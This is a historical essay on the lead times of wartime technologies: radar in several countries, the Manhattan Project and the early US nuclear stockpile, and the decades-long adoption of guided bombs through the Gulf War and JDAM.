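| Country | First detection of an aircraft with pulses | First service use | Radar guides fighters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Mid-1935 | Spring 1937 | September 1939 |
| Germany | Early 1936 | About 1938 | 1941 locally; February 1944 through a central network |
| United States | Late 1934 | 1940 | February 1942, from aircraft carriers |
| Japan | About 1941 | Late 1941 | Not before the surrender |

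The date of the first American detection is uncertain, because DeGering gives April 1936 instead. On either date, Britain was not far ahead in research, but it was well ahead in the last column of the table.

The Office of the Secretary of Defense study, written for the Director of Net Assessment, considers Germany's early sets the most accurate and rugged in the world. They also worked in battle. On the second day of the war, German radar detected a British raid on Wilhelmshaven, but the fighters took off only as the bombers were leaving. On 18 December 1939 the fighters were ready, and only 10 of 24 British bombers got home.

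That success depended on a small, well-prepared local defence. Elsewhere the Luftwaffe connected its radars to its ground observers' telephone network, which was too slow and carried too few calls. Each air district defended its own targets, and no filter room combined their reports. At night, controllers sometimes sent up extra fighters when they heard the noise of their own aircraft, and the fighters then shot at each other. The Luftwaffe did not centralise the network until February 1944, eight years after the German navy's contractors first detected an aircraft with radio pulses.

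The United States had a similar problem at Pearl Harbor. On 7 December 1941 the Army had six mobile SCR-270 warning radars around Oahu. The operators of one detected the Japanese aircraft at close to its maximum range of 150 miles, reported them and tracked them for almost half an hour. Only two people were on duty at the information centre that received the report, and the senior one had stood only one watch there before. He had no equipment for telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones, assumed that these were American B-17 bombers and did not telephone the fighter wing. The fighters could not have taken off quickly anyway, because their alert level was too low.

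The Army had a working prototype of this radar in June 1938. By the time of the attack, it had spent three and a half years producing and deploying the sets, but had not yet given the centre enough trained people or set approach routes for friendly aircraft.

The US Navy was better prepared. By December 1941 all its carriers had warning radar, and it had asked their crews how to improve the equipment and the sharing of information. It had also begun adding plotting rooms and teaching British methods of fighter control. In February 1942 the carrier *Lexington* used radar to direct fighters against Japanese bombers well before the bombers reached the ships. Crews of surface ships took longer to learn to use radar well. From August to November 1942 American ships suffered heavy losses in five night battles off Guadalcanal against a Japanese fleet that had much less radar. In January 1943 the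 Navy introduced a central room on each ship to combine radar with other information.

In 1941 Japan's army had 120 continuous-wave radar sets along the coast of the Sea of Japan, but they were inaccurate at long range. Missions to Germany that winter brought back information about pulsed radar. The navy had its first land-based production sets, which had a range of 35 miles, in late November. None of the ships or aircraft it sent to Pearl Harbor had radar.

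### Microwave radar

Chain Home used wavelengths of around 10 metres and needed towers up to 350 feet tall. Shorter waves allow a much smaller aerial to produce a narrow beam, so a radar using microwaves, which are about 10 cm long in this case, can fit on an aircraft and still locate a target precisely. German researchers understood this in the 1930s, but they were short of staff and could not generate microwaves with enough power. In January 1939 Germany officially decided to concentrate on longer waves.

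In February 1940, John Randall and Harry Boot at the University of Birmingham ran the first cavity magnetron, a small device that generated powerful microwaves. British researchers used it without fully understanding how it worked.

Seven months later, in September 1940, Tizard led a mission that took the magnetron to the United States, where Bell Laboratories soon put it into production. Within a month, a committee of American scientists recommended a central laboratory for microwave radar. This became the Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which produced 150 different radar systems during the war.

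British escort ships began to carry microwave radar sets in 1941, a little over a year after the magnetron first ran. The US Navy began fitting the sets to submarines in large numbers in 1942. RAF aircraft began using them to hunt U-boats in March 1943, 37 months after the magnetron's first run. Chain Home had taken about 55 months to reach the field at scale.

Chain Home was a national network, so a fairer comparison for an aircraft set is the RAF's earlier anti-submarine radar, which used waves longer than a metre. An early version found an aircraft carrier through cloud in September 1937, and most of the RAF's maritime aircraft had an improved model by the second half of 1941. That took about four years, probably about a year longer than microwave radar took for the same job.

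The microwave sets benefited from what crews had learned with the older ones. The earlier radar could find a surfaced U-boat at 10 to 20 miles, but it lost contact once the aircraft came within three quarters of a mile, which was still too far for the crew to see the submarine at night. A powerful searchlight, the Leigh Light, solved this problem but entered service only in June 1942. By the time microwave radar arrived, the RAF had the lights, crews who were used to radar and scientists who studied how best to search. Electronics firms also had years of experience with radar, and the American programme had strong central direction and plenty of money. These advantages are hard to separate from the urgency of the war.

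After the improved metre-wave radar arrived, U-boats were sinking about 10 ships for each submarine lost. By the spring of 1943, the figure had fallen to 0.8. Codebreaking, searchlights and better search methods contributed to the fall, along with radar.

### Would faster research have helped?

In Britain, faster research would have saved little time on Chain Home. The scientists had a useful pulsed set by July 1935, five months into a 55-month lead time. After that, when the system was ready depended mainly on building masts, ordering equipment and training people to use the reports. Faster research would have helped more with night fighting, because the airborne sets of 1940 still had too short a range.

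Germany had good enough radar sets in 1939, and its main obstacle was organisation. The German navy kept its warning radar secret from the Luftwaffe until July 1938, then told Hermann Göring, the Luftwaffe's commander, to invent his own. Better research would have helped Germany later, when it needed microwave radar.

The United States lacked urgency about radar before 1939 and was then short of people to operate and maintain it. In September 1941 the US Navy estimated that it would need 2,000 maintenance technicians and more than 10,000 operators by the middle of 1942. It sent men to a Canadian radar school but expected to have fewer than half of the people it needed in time.

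Faster research would probably have helped Japan more than any other country. By one estimate, it had only 5 to 10 per cent of the researchers that the United States considered necessary for a full radar programme. Its radar at the end of the war was roughly as good as Britain's had been in 1940. But better designs alone would not have given Japan a working air-defence system, because it was also short of good vacuum tubes, and its army and navy ran separate programmes that produced incompatible equipment.

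## How long did the atomic bomb take?

The atomic bomb took a little over six and a half years from the discovery of fission, in December 1938, to Hiroshima, in August 1945. The United States then needed another four to six years to build an arsenal it could use at scale. Before Hiroshima, most of the time was spent making uranium and plutonium fit for a bomb. After the war, the country was also short of other bomb parts and people who could assemble them, and it had little reason to hurry.

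As with radar, the answer depends on the starting point. The discovery of fission showed that a uranium nucleus could split, but nobody sustained a chain reaction, which a bomb depends on, until December 1942. Counting from then, the United States took 32 months to use the bomb on Hiroshima and between six and a half and eight and a half years to build an arsenal, which is close to the jet engine's seven. Only three weeks passed between the first test explosion and the first use in war, because the factories were already running.

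### From fission to Hiroshima

A uranium nucleus can split when a neutron hits it. This releases energy and usually two more neutrons, which may split other nuclei in turn. This chain reaction produces heat if it is controlled and can cause a huge explosion if it isn't.

| Date | Event | Months since fission |
|---|---|---|
| December 1938 | Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split uranium in Berlin | 0 |
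| February 1940 | Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculate that a bomb needs far less uranium than expected | 14 |
| July 1941 | Britain's MAUD Committee concludes that a bomb is feasible | 31 |
| December 1941 | The United States moves from research to development | 36 |
| June 1942 | The Manhattan Project officially begins | 42 |
| December 1942 | The first reactor runs in Chicago, and Roosevelt approves $400 million for production plants | 48 |
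| July 1944 | Los Alamos abandons its first plutonium bomb design | 67 |
| July 1945 | Trinity, the first test explosion, in New Mexico | 79 |
| August 1945 | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | 80 |

News of fission spread quickly, and by the end of 1939 scientists had published more than a hundred papers on it. Governments were slower to act. The US Naval Research Laboratory provided $1,500 for experiments and the Army $6,000. President Roosevelt set up a uranium committee in October 1939, after Albert Einstein warned him that Germany might be working on a bomb, but the committee had a small budget and a cautious chairman, Lyman Briggs.

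Frisch and Peierls, two refugees at the University of Birmingham, made the bomb look practical. They were free to work on it because the British considered them a security risk and had kept them out of radar research. Their memorandum led to the MAUD Committee, which told the British government in July 1941 that a bomb deserved the highest priority. The committee also sent its reports to Washington and heard nothing back. According to the Office of the Secretary of Defense study, when committee member Mark Oliphant visited Briggs that August, he found that Briggs had locked the reports in a safe and shown them to nobody. Oliphant then lobbied leading American scientists. In October Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research, took the British findings to Roosevelt. On 6 December, the day before Pearl Harbor, Bush reorganised the work of Briggs's committee to develop ways of making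 the material and to start designing the bomb.

Getting from the Birmingham calculation to that decision took 22 months, more than a quarter of the time from the discovery of fission to Hiroshima. Missing physics caused little of this delay, since the British had finished their main study of uranium separation by December 1940. The scientists still had to persuade officials that the project was worth the money.

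Other countries knew the principle but made little progress toward a bomb. According to *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), an official history, Germany had discovered fission and had able physicists, but it was little nearer to a bomb in 1945 than at the start of the war. Britain had done much of the early theory but could not spare the resources for the factories while fighting for survival, so it sent its scientists to the American project.

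### Why was the material so hard to make?

Natural uranium is almost all uranium-238, which cannot sustain the chain reaction a bomb needs. Only about 0.7 per cent is uranium-235, which can. The two are chemically identical, so engineers could not separate them chemically and had to exploit the difference in their weights, which is only about one per cent.

The shortage of uranium-235 also held back the science. By March 1940 physicists at Columbia University and the University of Minnesota had shown that uranium-235 was the isotope that slow neutrons split. A bomb would need fast neutrons, but as Gosling explains, physicists could not find out by experiment whether these would work until they had an enriched sample.

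Using plutonium avoided the separation problem. Inside a reactor, some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium, which chemists can extract because it is a different element. But this method required large reactors, and no reactor had ever run when the Americans chose it.

In May 1942 James Conant, one of the project's scientific leaders, had to choose among five methods, and nobody knew which would work on an industrial scale. He decided to pursue all five at once, with a pilot plant for each and full-sized plants for the most promising. General Leslie Groves, an Army engineer who had supervised the building of the Pentagon, took over the project that September and had chosen the main sites by the end of the year.

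Work at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, had already begun when Roosevelt authorised the project on 28 December 1942, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Oak Ridge, TN*. The site eventually had three uranium plants, each using a different process, one of which had not been on Conant's list. The largest plant, K-25, covered two million square feet. Construction was under way by September 1943, according to the K-25 Virtual Museum. The three plants eventually worked together, and material from the other two went to the electromagnetic plant, Y-12, for the final stage.

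Construction of the plutonium plant at Hanford, Washington, began in January 1943, according to the Linda Hall Library's *The Atomic Age*. Enrico Fermi's team had run the first reactor only a month earlier. A pilot reactor at Oak Ridge was supposed to show how to make plutonium in quantity, but it did not start until November 1943. If Groves had waited for it before starting at Hanford, he would have lost at least ten months, and the first plutonium bomb would probably not have been ready until the spring of 1946.

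Building several plants at once was the most expensive way to do the job. The United States spent $2.05 billion on the project up to mid-1946, or about $16 billion in 1986 prices, according to *History of the Nuclear Stockpile* by Norris, Cochran and Arkin. One National Park Service account says the project employed more than 130,000 people, while another, *Science & Engineering of the Manhattan Project*, says well over 600,000. The lower figure is probably close to the peak workforce, and the higher one is probably everyone who ever worked on the project.

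Even with all this money and labour, output was slow at first. The historian Alex Wellerstein reconstructed the shipments from declassified records in *Manhattan Project fissile material inventories* (2025). By late October 1944, Oak Ridge had sent Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bombs, only about 6 per cent of the enriched uranium used in the Hiroshima bomb. The total shipped reached half the required amount by 25 March 1945 and the full amount around 17 July, less than three weeks before the attack. By then the daily rate was more than six times the October rate.

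The design of that bomb was ready months earlier. It was a "gun" type, which fires one piece of uranium into another, and field tests in late 1944 had removed most doubts about it. Los Alamos never exploded a complete one before Hiroshima, and could hardly have spared the uranium for a test. Wellerstein estimates that there would not have been enough for a second bomb until mid-September. A faster design team would have saved almost no time on the uranium bomb, because it would still have had to wait for uranium from Oak Ridge.

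### The plutonium result of 1944

The plutonium bomb's design came closer to delaying it. Los Alamos had planned to use a gun for plutonium too, in a weapon called Thin Man. The chemist Glenn Seaborg had warned that plutonium left in a reactor for some time would pick up extra neutrons and partly turn into another form, plutonium-240. It would start the reaction too early and melt the bomb before its parts came together.

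In the summer of 1944, scientists measured plutonium from the Oak Ridge pilot reactor and found that Seaborg was right. On 17 July the project's leaders abandoned Thin Man. The only remaining way to use plutonium in a bomb was implosion, which uses explosives to squeeze the plutonium from all sides. Implosion "looked like a long shot", according to the Department of Energy's online history of the project. If it failed, Hanford's entire output would be useless for the war.

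Seaborg had foreseen the problem in theory, but only measurements on plutonium from a working reactor showed that it ruled out the gun design. The pilot reactor was therefore valuable, even though Hanford had not waited for it. Without the pilot reactor, Los Alamos might have learned this only when Hanford's plutonium arrived in 1945, with much less time to find another design.

Los Alamos could change course because it was already working on an alternative, implosion. Seth Neddermeyer had been experimenting with it for some time, though the project had low priority and few colleagues took it seriously. In late 1943 the mathematician John von Neumann suggested an improvement that won over the laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer. After the July decision, Oppenheimer reorganised much of the laboratory around implosion, with separate divisions for the explosives and for the bomb's design.

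On 7 August 1944 Groves gave General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, a new timetable. He promised a uranium gun bomb by 1 August 1945, with one or two more by the end of that year. He also promised smaller implosion bombs between April and June 1945 if the experiments went well. The uranium bomb was ready almost exactly on time. The first implosion device exploded at Trinity on 16 July, about two weeks late.

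The change of design probably delayed the bomb by only a few weeks, surprisingly little given how serious the change seemed. Wellerstein's figures suggest that Los Alamos did not have enough plutonium for even one implosion bomb until about the end of May 1945, roughly six weeks before Trinity. A gun-type bomb would have needed more plutonium, so it might not have been ready any sooner.

If implosion had failed, the main effect would have been fewer bombs. Wellerstein estimates that with uranium guns alone, the United States could have dropped about one bomb every two months at mid-1945 production rates. Hanford produced enough plutonium in August 1945 for two implosion bombs, and by October it was making enough for three a month.

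### The aircraft and the crews

The project also needed an aircraft that could carry a bomb of about five tons. The choice was between the new American B-29 and the British Lancaster. According to the National WWII Museum's *Delivering the Atomic Bombs*, the Lancaster's bomb bay was too narrow, and General Arnold would not let a foreign aircraft carry the weapon. In December 1943 the Army began modifying a single B-29.

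Tests with dummy bombs in March 1944 went badly. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, the casing for Fat Man, the implosion bomb, wobbled as it fell because its tail fins were misaligned. The first three bombs stuck briefly in the aircraft before dropping. A fourth fell out on the way to the range and badly damaged the bomber. Engineers replaced the release mechanism with the type used on the Lancaster.

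The Army ordered a production batch of modified B-29s on 22 August 1944, and the first three had reached Wendover airfield in Utah by mid-October. The unit that would fly them, the 509th Composite Group under Colonel Paul Tibbets, formed officially in December. Its crews practised with dummy bombs and moved to the Pacific island of Tinian in May and June 1945.

Training added nothing to the lead time because the aircraft and crews were in place before there was enough material for a bomb. The crews had started training more than seven months before Hiroshima and needed to prepare for only a few missions. Preparing an air force to use dozens of bombs was a much bigger job, and the United States had barely begun it when the war ended.

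### From Hiroshima to an arsenal

The United States had two atomic weapons at the end of 1945. The figures below come from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*, a fact sheet from the early 1990s.

| Year | Weapons in the stockpile | Built during the year | Retired during the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
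| 1946 | 9 | 7 | 0 |
| 1947 | 13 | 4 | 0 |
| 1948 | 50 | 43 | 6 |
| 1949 | 170 | 123 | 3 |
| 1950 | 299 | 264 | 135 |
| 1951 | 438 | 284 | 145 |
| 1952 | 841 | 644 | 241 |
| 1953 | 1,169 | 345 | 17 |

The retirements include weapons withdrawn for conversion or modification, so some of the weapons "built" from 1950 onwards may be old ones remade.

Other sources give higher numbers. Norris and colleagues estimated 700 weapons by 1950, but they were writing before the government released its totals for 1949 onwards. Robert Norris's *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (2013) now relies on the official figures. A table by Gartner in *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives 11 weapons for 1946, 32 for 1947, 110 for 1948 and 369 for 1950. Gartner's figures may be higher partly because they were counted later in each year, since Norris and colleagues' figure of 13 for 1947 is for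 the end of June. In either series the arsenal was tiny for two years after the war and passed 100 in 1948 or 1949.

### Was material still the bottleneck?

Histories of the period usually attribute the small stockpile to scarce material, and there is good evidence for this. Hanford's reactors had serious problems after the war, and in March 1946 the operators shut one down to make it last longer. According to Wellerstein, monthly plutonium output more than halved between November 1945 and the autumn of 1946. Uranium ore was also scarce. Hewlett and Duncan's *Atomic Shield*, the official history of the Atomic Energy Commission, reports that early in 1947 the known stocks seemed barely enough to keep producing a modest number of weapons.

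A lack of plutonium cannot fully explain why there were only nine weapons in 1946. By Wellerstein's estimate, Hanford had separated enough plutonium by the middle of that year for about 32 bombs like the one dropped on Nagasaki. Trinity, Nagasaki and the two tests at Bikini Atoll that July used four bombs' worth, leaving enough for 28. Wellerstein had to read the plutonium totals by eye from a blurred graph, and some of the metal must have been in processing or experiments, but these reasons alone probably don't explain the gap between 28 and nine.

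According to Norris and colleagues, the explosive castings and the initiators, small components that start the chain reaction, were also scarce. The initiators contained polonium, which loses half its radioactivity in about four months, so technicians had to keep checking them. Acceptable new castings became available only in April 1947, and the first production-model Fat Man entered the stockpile that month.

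Some of the uranium also went unused until a better design was ready. By the end of 1946 Oak Ridge had shipped enough for 17 Hiroshima-type bombs, but that design used uranium inefficiently. Los Alamos preferred to develop new cores that combined uranium with the scarcer plutonium, and the first of these entered the stockpile by the end of 1947. In this case, faster research could have enlarged the arsenal directly.

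### Who could put a bomb together?

The military could not keep the early bombs ready for use, because some of their parts would not last once assembled. The batteries, for example, took a day to charge, had to be recharged after three days, and then had to be replaced. Assembling a Fat Man had taken a team of scientists about a week during the war, and most of them went home afterward.

In August 1946 Norris Bradbury, Oppenheimer's successor at Los Alamos, told Groves that the country's most serious atomic weakness was its lack of an organisation to assemble bombs. Bradbury thought that in an emergency factories could make the parts sooner than anyone could find and train a crew to assemble them. According to *The Sandia Pioneers* (Abrahamson, 2002), Colonel Gilbert Dorland formed a special Army battalion near Albuquerque that month to do the work, with about sixty young engineering officers.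 None of them had studied atomic energy, and many of the scientists doubted that soldiers could do the job.

Dorland divided the job into nuclear, electrical and mechanical tasks, so each officer had to learn only one and the three groups could work at the same time. By the end of 1946 they had assembled a bomb and loaded it onto a B-29, and practice eventually cut the assembly time from days to hours. They also had to learn to work abroad, because a B-29 could not fly from the United States to Soviet targets and back. That work required a climate-controlled building that cargo aircraft could carry, so an Army engineering office designed one from light panels.

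In November 1947, more than two years after Hiroshima, the team carried out its first full exercise. It flew the parts of six bombs by a long route to Wendover, finished assembling them there and handed them to the 509th, which flew practice missions. One bomber then dropped a bomb without its nuclear core over a range in California, and the explosives went off at the right height. The exercise involved six bombs, while the military believed it needed a few dozen assembly teams. Regular monthly exercises began only in mid-1948.

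Bombers were also scarce. Jacob Battle writes in a West Point report that in 1947 Strategic Air Command, the force responsible for atomic attack, was at half strength and had only 22 B-29s able to carry the weapon. That was still more than the 13 bombs in the official stockpile. The shortage of bombers would have mattered more in a long campaign, because the Soviet air force would have shot some of them down. The Navy had no aircraft that could carry a Fat Man bomb when the war ended, and a naval team first assembled the bomb aboard ship in November 1948.

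### How much of the delay was a choice?

The United States ran the project at full speed during the war and slowed down afterward. In the autumn of 1945 Hanford was producing enough plutonium for more than three bombs a month, yet the country added only seven weapons to its stockpile in 1946 and four in 1947. Congress spent much of 1946 arguing over who should control atomic energy, while the United Nations discussed putting it under international control. Groves put off long-range plans until January 1946 because he expected a new law, then went ahead without one.

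The new civilian Atomic Energy Commission took over on 1 January 1947. Hewlett and Duncan describe Los Alamos at that time as "but a shell" of its wartime self, with run-down buildings and most of its famous scientists gone. Oppenheimer, who now chaired the commission's scientific advisers, learned that the laboratory had not seriously explored new weapons in the 17 months since the war.

Secrecy made planning harder. Until early 1947 only Groves and a handful of his staff knew how many bombs there were. The commission's chairman would give the scientific advisers the number only by word of mouth and to within 20 per cent. President Truman did not learn the true state of the stockpile until 1947. One witness remembered that he "looked grim and gray".

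A country at war would have built the arsenal faster. The reactors would still have worn out and the assembly teams would still have needed training, but the scientists would have stayed and the factories making the other parts would have kept running. The four to six years it took after Hiroshima are therefore a poor guide to the shortest possible time.

### When did mass production begin?

The United States began mass-producing atomic bombs in March 1949, if mass production means making a standard weapon in factories. Some writers say it could not do so until after 1950, which is too late by a year or more. In April and May 1948, Los Alamos tested new designs in the Pacific, including one that gave 75 per cent more explosive power from the same amount of material. It built these improvements into the Mark IV, which Norris and colleagues call the first mass-produced atomic bomb. Production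 of the Mark IV continued until April 1951.

Specialised factories were also taking over from the laboratories. In 1949 a plant in Kansas City began making electrical and mechanical parts, Hanford started making the plutonium cores as well as the plutonium, and an ordnance works in Iowa took over assembly. The country built 123 weapons that year, more than twice as many as in all previous years combined.

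The claim fits the history better if it means production on the scale of the later Cold War. Annual warhead output was still in the hundreds in the early 1950s. It reached the thousands only after the government built new reactors, uranium plants and assembly works, and it passed 7,000 in 1959. Between fiscal years 1952 and 1964, the United States spent about six times as much on warheads, adjusted for inflation, as it had on the Manhattan Project.

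An arsenal can be large enough to matter in a war well before output reaches the thousands. American planners in the late 1940s estimated that defeating the Soviet Union would take about 400 atomic bombs. The United States had that many in 1951, almost six years after Hiroshima. A looser standard would put the date at about the middle of 1949, shortly before the Soviet Union tested its own bomb. By then the United States had a standard bomb in production, more than a hundred in store and teams that practised assembling them.

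## Why did guided bombs take decades to become standard?

Guided bombs took far longer to reach the field at scale than jets, radar or the atomic bomb. German aircraft sank a battleship with them in September 1943, but the first large American air campaign to use mostly guided bombs was probably the one that began in Afghanistan in October 2001, 58 years later. For about the first 25 of those years, guided bombs were too crude or too scarce for routine use. The laser-guided bomb changed that in 1968, yet the US Air Force put guided weapons at the centre of its plans only after the 1991 Gulf War. It then needed most of another decade to field a cheap guided bomb that worked through cloud.

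### From Fritz X to Vietnam

Fritz X, the bomb that sank the *Roma*, weighed about one and a half tons. A crewman in the aircraft steered it by radio while watching it fall. Fifteen Dornier bombers, each carrying one Fritz X, attacked the Italian fleet as it sailed to surrender to the Allies. Two of the bombs hit the *Roma*, and another damaged a second battleship.

The United States began using its own radio-guided bomb, Azon, in 1944. The name was short for "azimuth only", because the crew could steer the bomb left or right but not change its range. Watts reports encouraging results in Italy and Asia. In May 1945 US Navy aircraft sank several Japanese ships near Borneo with the BAT, a bomb that homed on its target by radar. According to the historian David Mets, whom Watts cites, Germany had by then experimented with nearly every kind of guidance that later came into wide use, except the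 laser.

Air forces did little with this head start. Most guided weapons of the next 25 years were unreliable, inaccurate or easy to counter. One reason was that their vacuum tubes and hand-soldered wiring often broke down, as crews found when they fired the Sparrow air-to-air missile over Vietnam. Rugged solid-state electronics became available for weapons only in the early 1970s.

Accuracy also seemed less urgent because an atomic bomb could miss by a long way and still destroy its target. Jeffrey Stern, a journalist who wrote a new history of the laser-guided bomb, says in the interview *How This Precision Weapon Reengineered Modern War* (2026) that the Cold War Pentagon mainly asked industry for better aircraft, bigger missiles and more nuclear weapons.

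In Vietnam, American pilots had to hit small, well-defended targets with unguided bombs. Washington also restricted what they could attack, for fear of killing Soviet or Chinese advisers. The hardest target was the Thanh Hoa bridge, which carried road and rail traffic south from Hanoi. Between 1965 and 1968, American pilots flew about 870 sorties against it and lost 11 aircraft without bringing down a span.

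### How does a laser-guided bomb work?

A laser-guided bomb is an ordinary bomb with a guidance kit attached. An attack has four steps:

1. A crew member points a laser, called a designator, at the target. It sends out pulses of near-infrared light, which the target reflects.
2. The pilot releases the bomb into the cone of air from which its sensor can detect the reflection. For the early bombs, this cone was about 6,000 feet wide at 12,000 feet above the target, and narrower lower down.
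3. A detector in the bomb's nose has four quarters. If one quarter receives more light than the others, the bomb is off course, and its fins turn it back.
4. The crew keeps the laser on the target until the bomb hits, about 30 seconds after release.

Cloud, smoke, dust or thick haze can scatter or block the light that a laser-guided bomb steers by. The crew also has to see the target to aim the laser.

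The laser-guided bomb took about three years to develop. Army engineers in Alabama had already built a pulsed laser and a detector when the Air Force began its project in spring 1965. Two companies then made rival prototypes. Autonetics did better at first, but Texas Instruments had a simpler and cheaper design. This let Texas Instruments make eight test drops while Autonetics made four, and its accuracy improved during the tests. It won the contract in May 1967, and its bomb, Paveway, went to Vietnam for combat tests a year later. *The Laser-Guided Bomb* (deLeon, 1974), a RAND Corporation history of the project, lists the rival prototypes and the early, repeated tests among the main reasons for this speed.

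More than half of the first 76 Paveways hit their targets directly. On 13 May 1972 fourteen F-4 fighters attacked the Thanh Hoa bridge with 24 laser-guided bombs and 48 ordinary ones, and knocked one end off its support. No trains crossed it for the rest of the year, although the North Vietnamese soon got lorries across again.

American aircraft dropped more than 10,500 laser-guided bombs in South-East Asia between February 1972 and February 1973. Watts reports that 48 per cent were direct hits and that, by one estimate, about half fell within 10 to 15 feet of the aim point. A few years earlier, when F-105 pilots dive-bombed heavily defended targets in North Vietnam with unguided bombs, half the bombs fell more than 500 feet away.

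The bombs were ready before enough aircraft could use them safely. At first, a second F-4 had to circle the target in a steady turn while a crewman aimed the laser out of the side of the cockpit, which made the aircraft an easy target for gunners over Hanoi. In April 1972, the wing that dropped the bombs received six Pave Knife pods, which hung under the aircraft and could keep the laser on the target while the pilot dived and turned. The wing lost two of them in July. General John Vogt, who commanded the air campaign, had so few pods that he planned his daytime raids on heavily defended areas according to their availability.

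### Why did the Air Force hesitate after Vietnam?

In 1973 analysts at RAND called the results of guided bombs "spectacularly good" and advised the Air Force to press ahead with them. The Air Force kept improving the bombs, and by 1991 it had more than a hundred aircraft that could find targets and guide laser bombs onto them, many of which could do so at night. But it still expected unguided bombs to do most of the damage in a war.

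Weather was the best reason for caution about laser-guided bombs. During the eleven-day bombing of North Vietnam in December 1972, crews could use them for only one eight-hour period. Vogt then took command of American air forces in Europe, and in 1975 he said that darkness or very bad weather covered nine months of the year there. Watts accepts that the problem was real but faults Vogt for dwelling on it instead of looking for a way around it. The Air Force found only in the late 1980s that humid European air weakened laser beams more than the air over Vietnam and Laos had. This supports Watts's criticism, because the Air Force would probably have checked much sooner if it had been serious about using the bombs in Europe.

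The F-16 fighter seemed to offer a cheaper way to bomb accurately, because its computer showed the pilot where an unguided bomb would land. If the error is five thousandths of the distance to the target, a pilot in a 45-degree dive who releases the bomb at 3,500 feet, about 4,950 feet from the target, misses by about 25 feet. That is close enough for a large bomb to damage many targets. A bomb released at 18,000 feet in the same dive misses by 127 feet.

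F-16s did very well in peacetime bombing contests, where they faced no enemy fire. Over Iraq in 1991, their pilots often dropped unguided bombs from around 18,000 feet to stay above guns and short-range missiles, and too many of their targets survived. Confidence in unguided bombs was therefore partly an honest mistake, which practice at realistic heights could have exposed. This mistake cannot explain the first years of the delay, because the F-16 entered service only at the end of the 1970s.

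Watts gives most weight to pilots' beliefs. Fighter squadrons had long respected the pilots who could bomb most accurately in a dive, and guided bombs made that skill less valuable. Pilots also cared more about their aircraft than about the bombs, and senior officers preferred to spend money on new aircraft. This explanation is plausible, but Watts only suspects the link with pilots' status, and it would be hard to prove.

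US Navy pilots were even slower to adopt guided bombs, and their attitudes were only part of the reason. In 1991 the Navy dropped 632 laser-guided bombs, while the Air Force dropped 8,345. Aircraft carriers had little room to store them, and commanders saved the ones they had for a ground offensive that lasted only 100 hours. In the first months of the war in Afghanistan, about half of the laser-guided bombs that Navy aircraft dropped on air defences missed. The crews had practised too little, and one of the targeting pods they used was unreliable.

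Cost seems to have mattered less. By the mid-2000s, a common type of laser-guided bomb cost about $24,000 complete, which was cheap if it replaced dozens of sorties against a bridge. The Air Force also wanted a version it could release at very low altitude in a war in Europe, but this was much more expensive and troublesome. The Secretary of the Air Force ended that programme in 1985, when less than a tenth of the planned kits were in stock, though production later resumed.

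Crews could find bridges and some other fixed targets by eye, so the lack of a battle network was not the main obstacle to using guided bombs against them. It mattered more for tanks moving far behind the front. By the early 1980s, a Pentagon programme called Assault Breaker had shown that missiles could deliver guided weapons against such tanks if long-range sensors found them first, but the Air Force remained sceptical.

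### Why did submariners adopt guided weapons so early?

Watts argues that forces adopt guided weapons early when their targets can move freely and unguided weapons are unlikely to hit them. His clearest example is the US Navy submariners' adoption of guided torpedoes. A submerged submarine can change depth as well as course, so a torpedo that runs straight at a fixed depth will almost certainly miss it.

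American work on homing torpedoes began with a meeting in December 1941. Seventeen months later, an aircraft sank a U-boat with the new Mark 24, which steered towards the noise of a submarine's propellers. Its electronics contained 21 vacuum tubes, so guidance was possible with old-fashioned electronics when the need was great enough.

During the Second World War, American submarines fired 106 guided torpedoes of a later type at enemy escort ships and scored 33 hits. That 31 per cent hit rate was well below what laser-guided bombs achieved in Vietnam. Even so, the Navy introduced only one new unguided torpedo after the war, and it carried a nuclear warhead to make up for its inaccuracy. Submariners also put up with serious faults in their guided torpedoes for years. Some Soviet nuclear submarines could outrun the Mark 37, and the much faster Mark 48 did not enter service until 1972.

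The US Army tried a guided missile called Shillelagh as a tank's main weapon, then returned to guns, whose shells usually arrive before an enemy tank can get out of the way. Watts thinks the Army was right, so slow adoption isn't always a sign of prejudice.

Bridges are harder to fit into this account because they don't move. Watts therefore widens it to cover any "elusive" target, including one that only a very accurate weapon can destroy. The wider version explains more cases but is harder to prove wrong. It also makes the Air Force's hesitation more puzzling, since unguided bombs had failed at Thanh Hoa for three years. The Air Force probably hesitated because fighter pilots still had plenty of other targets they could hit with ordinary bombs, whereas submariners hunting submerged submarines had no other non-nuclear weapon that worked.

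### The Gulf War and satellite guidance

The 1991 Gulf War changed the Air Force's mind about guided bombs. A small group of planners, including David Deptula and John Warden, built the air campaign around guided weapons. Laser-guided bombs broke open concrete aircraft shelters that most observers had thought nearly invulnerable. The Gulf War Air Power Survey, the Air Force's official study, found that F-117 stealth aircraft hit their aim points with nearly 80 per cent of their bombs. GAO later argued that the rate might have been as low as 55 per cent, which was still far higher than the rate for unguided bombs.

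Clouds remained a problem. On the second day of the war, 22 of the 42 laser-guided bombs that F-117s released missed because of the weather. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Air Force leaders decided before the war ended that they needed a weapon that was accurate in any weather. That weapon became the Joint Direct Attack Munition, or JDAM, a tail kit that steers an ordinary bomb to a set of map coordinates.

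The kit uses the Global Positioning System (GPS), a network of satellites that broadcast their positions and the exact time. A receiver in the bomb measures how long the signals from at least four satellites take to arrive and uses this to work out its position. Motion sensors track the bomb between these readings and take over if it loses the signals. A computer compares the bomb's position with the coordinates that the crew entered before release, and moves the tail fins to correct the bomb's course. Radio signals pass through cloud and smoke, and the crew can leave as soon as it drops the bomb. But the bomb will hit the wrong place if the coordinates are wrong, and the original version could not follow a moving target.

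JDAM entered service in December 1998. In the 1999 war over Kosovo only the B-2 bomber could carry it, and B-2s dropped 652 of them. Nearly 90 per cent landed well within the planned accuracy of 13 metres. By 2001 almost every American combat aircraft could carry it.

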